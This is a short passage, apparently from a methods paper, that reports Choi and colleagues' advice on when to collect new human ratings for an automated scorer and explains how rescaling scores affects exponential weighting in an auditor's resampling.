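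Choi and colleagues call for new human ratings after any change to the scorer, its prompt, the scoring rule or the human standard of quality. They suggest a small pilot if only the prompts or responses change. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect their forecast for a given divergence, but it changes exponential weights at a fixed temperature, so the auditor has to recalculate $M$ and draw a new weighted sample.
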